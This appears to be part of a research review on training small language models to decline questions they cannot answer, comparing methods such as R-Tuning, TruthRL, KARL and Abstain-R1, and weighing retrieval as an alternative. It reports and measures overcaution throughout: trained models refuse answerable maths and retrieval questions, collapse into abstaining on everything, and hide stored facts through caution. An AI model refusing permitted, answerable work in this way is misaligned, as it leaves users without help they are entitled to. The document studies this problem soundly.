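In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) instead leave doubtful questions out of the fine-tuning data. They train a probe on a model's activations for 10,000 questions to separate the questions the model answers correctly from those it doesn't. For questions near the probe's boundary between the two groups, the activations don't clearly indicate whether the model will answer correctly. They then apply the probe to new questions and fine-tune the model on only the 25% farthest from the boundary.

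They tested this on the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3. Their overall score combines how well a model answers questions it knows with how well it declines the others. On TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, both models scored about 3 points higher than with R-Tuning. On three other question sets, Llama gained about 5 points and Qwen gained between 0.5 and 3. The method gives cleaner training examples, but it also removes the ones that would show the model where to set its confidence threshold.

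Phi-4's developers kept the questions that the model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes wrongly. Preference training on these questions taught it to favour the right answer over declining, and declining over a wrong answer.

### Three rewards

Reinforcement learning can build this ranking into the score. As in the earlier scoring rule, a right answer gets 1 point, an abstention gets 0 and a wrong answer gets a penalty. Developers don't have to mark questions as known or unknown in advance, because the model tries several answers to each question during training, and those answers show whether it tends to get the question right. The training signal is therefore specific to the model and changes as it learns.

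Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this with a penalty of 1 in *TruthRL*. They trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others, without documents. The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 8B over the four sets.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 53% | 15% | 38% |
| R-Tuning | 20% | 34% | 47% | 37% |
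| Reinforcement learning, no credit for abstaining | 37% | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning, three rewards | 31% | 21% | 49% | 60% |

R-Tuning lowered Llama's attempt rate without improving its selective accuracy, so the extra abstentions were no better than random ones. When trained with three rewards instead, the model abstained about as often but gave 50% more right answers and far fewer wrong ones. R-Tuning did better on Qwen2.5 7B, raising selective accuracy from 27% to 46%, but training with three rewards raised it to 59%.

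Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining when the model had documents in its input. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. As intended, the trained Llama model attempted fewer questions as the reward rose (85%, 76% and 66%), and its selective accuracy increased (68%, 74% and 76%). But when the reward rose from 0 to 0.5, the share of questions it answered correctly fell by 6 percentage points, while the share it answered incorrectly fell by less than 4.

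#### The abstention trap

The usual training algorithm compares several replies to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. If a model gives three wrong answers and abstains once, the average is −0.75, so the abstention becomes more likely. If it gives two right answers and one wrong answer and abstains once, the average is 0.25, so the abstention becomes less likely. If it abstains every time, all the scores are equal and it learns nothing from that question.

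A model that lacks most of the answers will produce many groups of responses that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that these groups dominated early training on abstention, so the model could learn to abstain on everything before it learned which questions it could answer. With the smallest of three batch sizes, Llama 3.1 8B soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

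Developers usually add a term that penalizes a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, but *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), a theoretical analysis of this kind of training, suggests that this may not be enough to prevent collapse. It derives how the collapse proceeds when a model's average reward starts below zero, and shows that the usual penalty on changes in outputs permits collapse more readily than a penalty on changes in the weights.

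Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by training in two stages. In the first stage, they reward only right answers on half of the questions, so abstaining is no better than answering wrongly. On the other half, and on every question in the second stage, the reward depends on the group of answers sampled for that question. If at least one answer is right, an abstention is penalised as much as a wrong answer. If none is right, an abstention earns a full point. When they rewarded only right answers throughout the first stage, the model stopped abstaining altogether. The second stage couldn't bring abstention back, because training can strengthen only replies that the model sometimes gives.

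The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The last two columns apply penalties of 1 and 3 to the trained models' answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 55% | 6% | −17 | −127 |
| Right answers only | 56% | 44% | 0% | 13 | −75 |
| Three fixed rewards | 35% | 12% | 54% | 23 | 0 |
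| KARL | 43% | 17% | 41% | 26 | −7 |

Models trained with KARL give more right answers than models trained with fixed rewards because KARL treats most of the grey zone as known. If a model tries a question eight times with a 25% chance of being right each time, there is a 90% chance that at least one answer will be right, in which case KARL deducts a point for abstaining. KARL suits a user who can tolerate errors, but fixed rewards produced the better model when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3. Fixed rewards also did better on Qwen2.5 7B with a penalty of 1, scoring 7 against KARL's 2, although the model trained with them answered only 17% of the questions.

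### Reinforced Hesitation in a 1.7-billion-parameter model

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained smaller models with three rewards, a method they called Reinforced Hesitation. Most of their experiments involve reasoning. In one, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B solved logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. When trained without a penalty for wrong answers, the model gave about 15% wrong answers, and a penalty of 1 cut that to below 2%. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles at one point, but later on only 10%. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

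Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on hard school mathematics. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.3% and lowered right answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.8%, but right answers fell from 88% to 63%.

Their medical experiment is more relevant to missing facts. They trained five copies of Qwen3-1.7B, each with a different penalty, on 25,600 four-option multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA. They tested the copies on 4,183 new MedMCQA questions and on MedQA, whose questions are much longer and describe patients.

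| Penalty | Threshold | MedMCQA attempt rate | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | MedQA attempt rate | MedQA selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 53% |
| 1 | 50% | 54% | 32% | 22% | 59% | 76% | 57% |
| 2 | 67% | 21% | 16% | 5% | 75% | 26% | 73% |
| 5 | 83% | 7% | 6% | 1% | 87% | 6% | 86% |
| 10 | 91% | under 1% | – | – | – | under 1% | – |

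The copies trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 were right more often than their thresholds required, so even a model of this size can learn to choose which questions to answer. But each improvement in accuracy also meant losing many right answers. Raising the penalty from 1 to 2 cut wrong answers by 17 percentage points and right answers by 16. At a penalty of 5, the model answered only one question in 14. At a penalty of 10, it stopped answering, which was reasonable because none of the medical copies reached the 91% selective accuracy that this penalty requires.

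Mohamadi and colleagues checked whether the models declined questions they would have got wrong, by looking at how the copy trained without a penalty answered those questions. In medicine, that copy answered 50% of all questions correctly, but only 38% of those the penalty-1 copy declined. Guessing among four options would get 25%. In mathematics, the equivalent figures were 88% and 34%. The 4-billion-parameter model was much better at identifying mathematics problems it would fail than the 1.7-billion-parameter model was at identifying such questions in medicine. The difference could come from the subject, the model's size or both. The subject could matter because a failed calculation often leaves signs of trouble in the reasoning, such as a contradiction, whereas a wrong medical fact may leave none.

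Training each medical copy took only 22 to 33 GPU-hours, so a small developer could afford it. Making one copy serve users with different needs is harder. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a mathematics model with a penalty that varied from question to question and was stated in the prompt. The model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A phone model that should answer more freely when the phone has no signal might therefore need two sets of weights.

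### Abstain-R1 and questions with no answer

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to recognize a different kind of unanswerable question, one that is flawed or has no known answer. For example, one question asks for the value of x² + y without defining y. The model should abstain and explain what is missing.

They started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, abstaining earned 0.3 points and a correct explanation earned another 0.7. On an answerable one, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. (All of these come on top of a point for using the required format.)

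Unlike the three-reward scheme, these rewards always score guessing above admitting ignorance when a question has an answer, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Applied to museum opening years, they would encourage a model to invent the years it didn't know. *Abstain-R1* therefore provides evidence that a small model can learn to notice defective questions, but little evidence about whether it can learn to notice when it doesn't know a fact.

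Liang and colleagues tried three penalties for wrongly abstaining. The table also includes two comparison models, one trained without unanswerable questions and one trained to copy more of DeepSeek-V3's reasoning instead of undergoing reinforcement learning.

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49% | 32% | 19% | 9% |
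| No penalty | 46% | 18% | 36% | 82% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57% | 20% | 23% | 64% |
| Penalty of 1 (Abstain-R1) | 57% | 22% | 20% | 68% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 68% | 32% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Copied more teacher reasoning | 47% | 29% | 24% | 78% |

Abstain-R1 improved on its starting model in almost every respect. But the version trained without unanswerable questions got 68% of the answerable ones right, so learning to abstain apparently lowered accuracy on those by about 10 percentage points.

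The model that copied more of the teacher's reasoning abstained more on both kinds of question and got fewer answers right. The student may have learned to imitate the teacher's abstentions without learning to check for the flaws that justified them. Differences in what the teacher and student know can't fully explain the result, because a problem that doesn't define y is unanswerable for both.

Abstain-R1 also declined more unanswerable questions than Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters (57%) and DeepSeek-R1 (52%), neither of which had this training. However, prompting alone can produce much of the gain. With five worked examples in the prompt, the original 3-billion-parameter model abstained on 59% of the unanswerable questions and the 32-billion-parameter model on 66%. Training also helped less on a separate test, Abstain-QA, where the trained model declined 40% of unanswerable questions,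 up from 30%.

### Does the training carry over to new subjects?

Abstention learned through rewards carries over to new factual questions fairly well. Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, which it had not trained on. Its wrong answers fell from 49% to 31%, while its right answers stayed at 44%. Gao and colleagues used KARL to train the same model on Natural Questions, then tested it on biomedical questions. Wrong answers fell from 44% to 10%, and right answers rose slightly, from 56% to 58%.

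Training on fixed examples can teach a model to abstain even in subjects where it should answer. After R-Tuning on factual questions, Llama abstained on 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and got 2% right, down from 83% before training. When trained with three rewards instead, it got 85% right and abstained on 3%.

Even when a model remains selective, its threshold for answering can shift from one set of questions to another. The medical model trained with a penalty of 1 attempted 54% of the questions from its own test set and 76% of those from MedQA, although it was slightly less accurate on the MedQA questions it attempted. A developer would need to check the attempt rate on each kind of question users are likely to ask. Independent tests of abstention-tuned models also show that the benefits vary between subjects.

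### The same recipe at different sizes

Cheng and colleagues applied their basic method to three sizes of Llama 2, giving each model labels based on its own answers. The table lists abstentions on questions labeled as known separately from abstentions on other questions.

| Parameters | Right | Wrong | Abstained, known | Abstained, unknown | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 29% | 6% | 19% | 46% | 83% |
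| 13B | 34% | 7% | 17% | 41% | 82% |
| 70B | 58% | 9% | 11% | 23% | 87% |

The paper concludes that larger models are better at distinguishing what they know, because right answers and correct abstentions together rose from 75% to 81%. But this total also depends on how many questions a model knows and how willing it is to answer. The largest model declined about 16% of the questions it knew, compared with 40% for the smallest, and answered 28% of those it did not know, compared with 12%. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width for known and unknown questions, these figures imply an AUROC of about 0.85 for the two smaller models and 0.87 for the largest. The ability to tell known from unknown questions therefore barely changed with a tenfold increase in size, and most of the rise in the total comes from the larger model knowing more and answering more freely.

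Zhang, Diao and colleagues report a stronger effect of size for R-Tuning. They measured average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are its right ones. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, R-Tuning changed the score of a 3-billion-parameter model by about 1 point or less in each of four tests. In three of the four, a 13-billion-parameter model gained between 10 and 17 points. After ordinary fine-tuning, that model's scores were unusually low in two of those tests, below those of the 7-billion-parameter version. The smallest model scored only about 25% on a four-option exam, the same as guessing, so it had few right answers to identify. Average precision also rises with accuracy, which favours larger models even if they are no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

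Both comparisons of model size are old, and neither includes a model below 3 billion parameters. They give no clear reason to train small models differently. Training a small model with labels based on its own answers already teaches it to abstain on more questions than a larger model, and training with rewards does the same without separate labels.

Reinforcement learning may still need an adjustment for models that know very little. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, a model that answers everything and gets 20% right starts with an average reward of −0.6, while one that gets 60% right starts at 0.2. The first average is low enough that training can collapse into constant abstention. To prevent this, developers could start with easier questions or a lower penalty, or reward only right answers on some questions at first, as Gao and colleagues did. The same adjustment would help a large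 model trained on questions equally hard for it.

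## What does abstention training cost in usefulness?

Training can teach a small model to decline questions it would have got wrong, but the model usually starts declining some that it would have got right as well. One way to express the cost is as a price, the number of right answers a model gives up for each wrong answer it avoids. If the model would have been right on a share p of the questions it now declines, the price is

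p / (1 − p)

If a model declines questions it would have answered with 20% accuracy, it loses one right answer for every four errors it avoids, a ratio of 0.25. The ratio is 1 at 50% accuracy and 4 at 80%. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and declining scores zero, then declining gives a better expected score when the ratio is below L. This is the confidence threshold expressed as a ratio.

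### Two ways of training a 3-billion-parameter model

*DeclineCraft* allows a direct estimate of how much usefulness is lost through abstention training. It generated 700 questions about the video game *Minecraft* that can be answered from a copy of the game's wiki dated 31 March 2025, and another 300 about features added to the game later. Each model received the five passages that ranked highest in a search of that copy, and it could also use its own knowledge.

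One of the 300 questions is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The right answer is 4, but the old wiki covers only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Gemma 4 31B's response was that the passages did not contain the answer, which counts as a correct abstention. Qwen3 32B's response was that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would therefore provide 0 points. That counts as an error, because an item's absence from an old wiki doesn't show that the game lacks it today.

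The researchers tested three models that other teams had trained to abstain, along with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. Two were trained with Trust-Align, a method that teaches a model to answer only from retrieved documents and to abstain otherwise, and the third is Abstain-R1. The last column gives the score per 100 questions over the whole test, with a penalty of 1. Those scores, the original models' attempt rates and Abstain-R1's accuracy on attempted questions are calculated from the published figures, with a partly right answer counted as half right and half wrong.

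| Model | Unanswerable: correctly abstained | Answerable: attempted | Answerable: right | Right when attempted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 98% | 49.1% | 50.3% | −19 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% | 52.2% | −2 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% | 61% | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | 96% | 57.9% | 60.5% | 1 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% | 57.4% | 1 |

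Trust-Align more than halved the share of answerable questions that each model got right. On the questions they still attempted, the 3-billion-parameter model was about as accurate as before, and the 7-billion-parameter model was slightly less accurate.

Trust-Align training seems to have made the models slightly worse at answering questions as well as much less willing to answer them. If it had made them much better at choosing which questions to answer, their accuracy on those questions should have risen clearly. The 3-billion-parameter model's choices were somewhat better than random, since the original model was right on about 57% of the questions the trained model answered and 43% of those it declined. But the trained model was right on only 52% of the questions it answered. At 7 billion parameters, the trained model scored 57% on the questions it answered, where the original would have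 scored about 65%.

#### Moving along a trade-off

A model can always abstain more on unanswerable questions by abstaining more on everything. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did this when thinking was turned off, with no change to its weights. With thinking on, it attempted 96% of the answerable questions and correctly abstained on 74% of the unanswerable ones. With thinking off, it attempted 79% of the answerable questions and abstained on 88% of the unanswerable ones. About 72% of its attempts were right in both modes, so it abstained more without getting better at choosing which questions to answer.

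Retrieval improved the trade-off. Across 40 combinations of model and thinking setting, supplying the five passages raised correct abstention from 17% to 56% on average, and raised the attempt rate on answerable questions from 91% to 97%. Letting models request up to two more rounds of passages lowered correct abstention to 46% and hardly changed accuracy. Among systems that attempted at least 95% of the answerable questions, the best rate of correct abstention was 21% without passages and 83% with them.

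*DeclineCraft* concludes that abstention training moves models along the trade-off between abstaining correctly and attempting answerable questions, without improving it. This looks right for Trust-Align. Its rates of correct abstention are only 2 points above the best untrained system's, within the margin of error, and it attempts little more than half as many answerable questions as that system.

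The conclusion fits Abstain-R1 less well. Some of its abstention comes from its prompt, since the untrained 3-billion-parameter model, given the same prompt, abstained correctly on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. Training then raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts by 3, which is a good trade. The comparison also includes many far larger models, so a 3-billion-parameter model that comes close to the best of them may have improved a good deal on its own starting point.

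Neither method was tested under the conditions it was designed for. Trust-Align teaches a model to abstain whenever the documents lack the answer, but this test also accepts answers from memory. Abstain-R1's training included no documents. The results therefore show how well the training transfers, and are only indirect evidence about questions a model must answer entirely from memory.

The score column depends on the penalty and on the share of unanswerable questions, which the researchers set at 30%. With these settings, Trust-Align 3B scores far better than the original model, but it would score even higher if it never answered. The 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing, because its right answers fell by about as much as its wrong ones.

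Developers can cause similar over-abstention with a prompt. In one experiment, six open models received one passage with each question and an instruction to answer only from it. They declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. When the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge, they declined 5–19% of the answerable ones. The question came from the passage provided in fewer than half of the answerable cases, so a model that obeyed the stricter prompt had to decline many questions even if it knew the answers.

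### Declining problems that need no recall

Models trained to abstain can also refuse too often on tasks where missing facts are not the difficulty. After R-Tuning on factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer most school mathematics problems. Abstain-R1 also solved fewer answerable problems than a version trained without unanswerable ones.

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a change of prompt alone can cause a related effect, which they call "abstention inflation". They gave models a set of facts and asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Every problem had a definite answer, but when they added "Unknown" as a third option, three commercial models chose it on 15–22% of the problems in one set and 39–69% in another with longer chains of deduction. In one comparison, accuracy fell from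 79% to 60%.

They then asked again about the problems on which the models had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 64% right. That sounds like proof that they could solve most of these problems, but with two options a guess is right half the time. If a model can solve a share α of the problems and guesses on the rest, it gets

α + (1 − α)/2

right, so 64% corresponds to an α of 28%. By this estimate, somewhat more than a quarter of the abstentions were on problems the model could solve, and the rest reflected real uncertainty. Even the 28% may be too high as a measure of what removing the option does, because the follow-up prompt also told the model to pay more attention and that the problem could be reasoned out.

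Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had the same effect, so Ling and colleagues conclude that merely adding an option triggers abstention. But the instructions were still to judge whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", so a model could reasonably treat "Cerulean" as "undetermined". Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option exam questions made little difference, which also suggests that an extra option isn't enough by itself.

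The effect of instruction tuning on abstention depends on model size. Ling and colleagues compared four Gemma 4 models before and after this tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. In the two smallest, E2B and E4B, which use about 2 and 4 billion parameters at a time, tuning raised accuracy but also made the models choose "Unknown" more often. In the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters, tuning still raised accuracy, but the difference in abstention largely disappeared. It shrank because the larger tuned models chose "Unknown" less often than the small tuned ones, and the larger untuned models chose it more often than the small untuned ones.

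They attribute this to training data that doesn't distinguish between declining a problem because it has no answer and giving up because it is hard, so training rewards both. Tests of the internal scores in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, suggest that fine-tuning on examples is the main source of the problem. Adding the option to answer "unknown" raised the score for that answer most in the version fine-tuned on examples and hardly at all in a version trained only by reinforcement learning. That fits the mathematics results, in which Llama still solved most of the school problems after reinforcement learning with three rewards.

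The commercial models ran on a partner company's servers, and Ling and colleagues warn that the public versions may perform very differently. The comparison by size is more dependable because it uses open models. None of these models had special abstention training, so the experiment shows only that small models are prone to abstaining on problems they can solve. A developer who uses a model running on a phone to sort messages into "urgent", "not urgent" and "unknown" should check how often it answers "unknown", whether or not it has had such training.

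### Do models withhold facts they have stored?

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 percentage points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Li's obscure questions, which suggests that caution can keep a model from giving many right answers.

Abstention on the fifth tier rose from 15% to 85%, but this can explain only part of the fall in the overall score, which is the average of seven tiers. Even if the older model had answered every fifth-tier question it attempted correctly and the newer one had got none right, the average would have dropped by about 12 points. At least 9 points of the fall must therefore come from other tiers.

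In his summary, Li attributes the lower score to "refusal policy, not capacity", but in his discussion he treats withheld knowledge as a plausible but unproven explanation. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size or full training data of either model, so Sonnet 4 may have stored fewer of the facts than the older model. The older model may also have guessed some answers correctly. A stronger test would make Sonnet 4 answer the questions it declined and count how many it got right.

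Changes within a single model are more informative. With thinking turned on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11 points lower on the same questions, which Li attributes mostly to more frequent abstention, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 14.6 points higher. Turning on thinking doesn't change which facts a model has stored, so either model's score, with or without thinking, can substantially understate what it has stored. Longer reasoning can also help or harm recall directly, so differences in caution may not explain all of these changes.

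The apparent loss also depends on the scoring. Scores for Anthropic's Opus models fell from 73.5% to 61.9% between versions 4.6 and 4.8 as the models declined more questions. When Li deducts a little for wrong answers, the newer versions largely regain their lead. These results show that caution can hide stored facts, but they probably all come from large models and don't measure how many facts it hides in small ones.

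### Answers between a guess and "I don't know"

A model that can't name a museum's opening year may still know roughly when it opened. Suppose it has a 30% chance of naming the right year, a 60% chance of naming the right decade and a 90% chance of naming the right half-century. If a less specific answer is worth v points instead of 1, giving it beats abstaining when

p > L/(v + L)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model shouldn't give the exact year, because its expected score is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the half-century is worth 0.4 points to a curious visitor, its expected score is 0.36 − 0.1 = 0.26, so the model should give it. The half-century is worth nothing to someone filling in a date on a form, so in that case the model should abstain.

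Less specific answers suit small models well, since a little general knowledge about a country or a building style can narrow down the date. They also reduce the harm from excess caution. When a model could have given the right year, the visitor loses 0.6 points if it gives only the half-century and a full point if it says "I don't know". But many tests, including AA-Omniscience, give no credit for less specific answers.

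If a model states its confidence, users can apply their own thresholds for trusting its answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, an answer with a 70% chance of being right gains an average of 0.4 points for a user who loses 1 point when it is wrong, but loses an average of 2 points for a user who loses 9. Whether the model simply answers or abstains, one of these users is worse off, but "1974, about 70% sure" can serve both. This works only if the stated confidence is roughly accurate, and Meng and colleagues found it badly calibrated at every model size they tested. A small model probably needs training to predict its own accuracy before its percentages are worth showing.

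Marking an answer for checking helps when checking it is easier than finding the answer. If a model suggests an uncertain title for a book, the user can search for that title. But a suggested opening year for a museum saves no effort, because the user still has to look up the year to confirm it. When accuracy is low, users also have to check more answers to find a correct one. A reader would have to check about ten of the references that the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 produced to find one they could verify.

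An abstention is more useful if it names what is missing, which Abstain-R1's training rewards. A user told "I would need the dog's weight" knows what to provide, unlike one told only "I don't know." If the model doesn't know what year a museum opened, it can suggest the museum's website. Such a reply takes little knowledge, so a small model can give it as well as a large one.

#### What users prefer

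The value of each kind of reply depends on who receives it, and a single satisfaction rating may not capture that value. Someone who asks when a museum opened and gets a wrong year will often not notice the error, and may rate the reply above "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues expect a similar preference in WildBench's scoring. Training a model on such ratings would probably teach it to guess.

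A better study would follow users until they had acted on the answer. It would record whether they noticed any error, what harm it caused, and whether those who got "I don't know" found the answer elsewhere or gave up. It should also test whether people respond differently to "about 70% sure" and "about 95% sure". If they treat every answer as certain, stating a confidence level protects them no better than guessing without one.

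Other software may also discard the warning, for example when a program copies only the year into a database and drops the "unverified" beside it. In that setting, an abstention that the program can detect is safer than a hedge written for people.

### Where the loss is small and where it is large

The table shows the losses from greater caution in several tests, per 100 questions. The first row compares two different models of undisclosed size, and the others compare a model with a version of it trained to abstain. In the *DeclineCraft* rows, wrong answers include errors on the unanswerable questions.

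| Test | More cautious model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini, compared with o4-mini | 2 | 49 | 0.04 |
| *DeclineCraft* | Abstain-R1 3B | 3 | 30 | 0.1 |
| *DeclineCraft* | Trust-Align 3B | 18 | 35 | 0.5 |
| Medical exam | Qwen3-1.7B, penalty of 1 | 18 | 28 | 0.6 |
| *DeclineCraft* | Trust-Align 7B | 23 | 24 | 1.0 |
| School mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B, R-Tuning | 81 | 10 at most | 8 or more |

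Abstention training reduces usefulness least when people ask a small model to recall obscure facts. The model would get few of those questions right anyway, so even poorly targeted abstention loses few correct answers. MiniCPM5-1B is a poor source of facts because it declines nearly every hard question, but it is still better than a model of its size that guesses.

Abstention can reduce usefulness much more on familiar facts. If a model gets 80% of questions about capital cities right and can't tell which ones it will miss, it loses four right answers for each error it avoids by declining. The loss is also large when the answer is in the input. In one case in *DeclineCraft*, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to name the mob (the game's word for a creature) that scares cave spiders, although the top passage included the statement that they "are scared of armadillos". A small model that summarizes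 or searches a user's own documents would be much less useful if it often did this.

Medicine falls in between. A wrong drug dose can do enough harm to justify losing 0.6 right answers, or even several, for each error avoided. But the medical model trained with a penalty of 5 answered only 7% of questions, and an app that declines the other 93% needs another source of answers to be useful.

Rewriting, sorting and similar tasks involve almost no recall errors for abstention training to prevent, so if the model starts declining them too, it becomes less useful with almost no benefit. Suppose that 900 of a phone assistant's 1,000 requests are of this kind and 100 are factual questions. On the factual questions, training avoids 50 wrong answers and gives up 5 right ones, a ratio of 0.1 successes lost per wrong answer avoided. If the model also starts to decline 2% of the other requests, it fails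 on 18 tasks it could have done, and the ratio rises to 0.46. At 5%, it rises to 1. A developer who measured abstention only on factual questions would miss most of these losses.

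## Can retrieval or a larger model supply the facts that do not fit?

A small model that declines most factual questions can still be part of a useful app if something else supplies the answers. The app can retrieve documents and add them to the model's input, or send the question to a larger model. Researchers have also trained small models from the start to look up facts in a separate store instead of memorizing them.

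### The steps of a search

Suppose someone asks a phone assistant when a provincial museum opened. Answering by retrieval takes five steps, and a model that has stored few facts can have trouble with each one.

1. The model decides whether to search. If it recognizes the museum's name but hasn't stored the year, it may answer without searching.
2. It writes a query, which requires understanding any acronym or nickname in the request.
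3. A search program ranks passages by the words they share with the query or by closeness in meaning, and returns the best few. If two museums have the same name, a model that has stored nothing about either may settle on the wrong one.
4. The model reads the passages. This depends mostly on language skill, but background knowledge helps it tell the year the museum opened from the year its building went up.
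5. It gives the year, searches again, or abstains because the year isn't there. A model that has stored little about the subject is less likely to notice that a retrieved year is implausible.

Jackson and colleagues call stored knowledge a prerequisite for using tools well. They support this with an example chat in which a model with little knowledge gets a worse result. The example shows how the problem can arise, but not how often it does.

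In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models a Wikipedia search tool and questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. The 32-billion-parameter model searched 3.0 times per question, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model searched only 1.7 times, although it had stored far fewer facts.

In one of their examples, both models had to name the country where the director of the film *The Great Silence* was born. The large model searched for the director, Sergio Corbucci, then for his birthplace, and correctly answered Italy. The small model didn't search. It wrongly recalled Sergio Leone as the director, wavered, and ended up saying that Corbucci sounded Spanish.

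Liu and colleagues also read 66 questions that the large model got right and a small model trained to imitate it got wrong. In 33, the small model relied on incorrect recall or discounted what it had retrieved, and in 23 it searched too little or badly. Faulty reasoning contributed to only 13 of the errors.

### Retrieval compared with a bigger memory

An early study, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), examined when retrieval works better than recall. Its method retrieves only when a model's memory is likely to be unreliable, with a separate cutoff for each type of question. The best combination used OpenAI's GPT-3 and answered 46.5% of PopQA questions correctly, 5.3 points more than any method without such a cutoff. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less because their memory was the better source for few questions, so they retrieved almost every time. This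 is expected if access to retrieval raises the confidence threshold for answering from memory, since few of a small model's answers meet a high threshold.

Retrieved documents can help a model more than a large increase in its size. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, tested SmolLM2, a family of small open models, with and without four short Wikipedia passages picked by a simple word-matching search. The PopQA questions in the table are about rarely viewed subjects, and SimpleQA Verified is a 1,000-question version of SimpleQA.

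| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA, rare subjects | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M, from memory | 25.4% | 22.7% | 1.4% |
| SmolLM2 360M, with passages | 52.2% | 36.9% | 17.9% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, from memory | 45.1% | 24.0% | 2.1% |

With retrieved passages, the small model beat one almost five times its size on all three tests. The extra parameters added about one percentage point on the rare subjects and the hard questions, while the passages added 14 points on the rare subjects and 16.5 on the hard questions. The small model still failed on 82% of the hard questions, so even with a basic search there are many questions on which it could abstain.

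Retrieval helped less in experiments at Apple. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) gave Wikipedia passages to a model with 410 million parameters. Its average on seven tests of specific knowledge rose from 38.5% to 41.6%, still below the 46.9% that a model with 1.4 billion parameters scored without retrieval. Several of these tests also measure everyday reasoning, which a passage can't improve much. When the passages came from general web text instead of Wikipedia, the score fell slightly.

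### Do small models use what they retrieve?

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, concluded that models with up to 7 billion parameters mostly fail to use retrieved information. Each model first answered questions from memory, to establish which answers it knew, and then answered them again with a passage that contained the correct answer. With the passage, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it hadn't known, and it failed on 42% of those it had known. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 10% and 57%. The most common failure was a reply that had almost nothing to do with the passage.

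One serious weakness of the test is that a reply had to match the expected answer exactly, so "The museum opened in 1974" would fail if the answer was "1974". Pandey estimates that more lenient scoring would raise the 14.6% to about 21%.

The passages themselves are a bigger problem. Pandey took them from a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia and accepted any passage that contained the words of the answer, which produced a match for 756 of 1,000 questions. A sample that small is unlikely to cover the subjects of three-quarters of the questions, and a passage can mention London without saying anything about the person whose birthplace the question asks for. The best search method in the study found a passage with the answer among its top 20 for only 23% of questions, which also suggests that many of the other matches were coincidences. The model was right to ignore the passage in those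 cases, so some of the refusals, which Pandey counts as 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures, may have been correct abstentions.

The evidence that irrelevant passages do harm is stronger. When Llama 3.1 8B was given passages from ordinary searches, most of them irrelevant, its score on Natural Questions fell from 24% to 17.5% or lower, depending on the search method. Telling a 3-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped made almost no difference.

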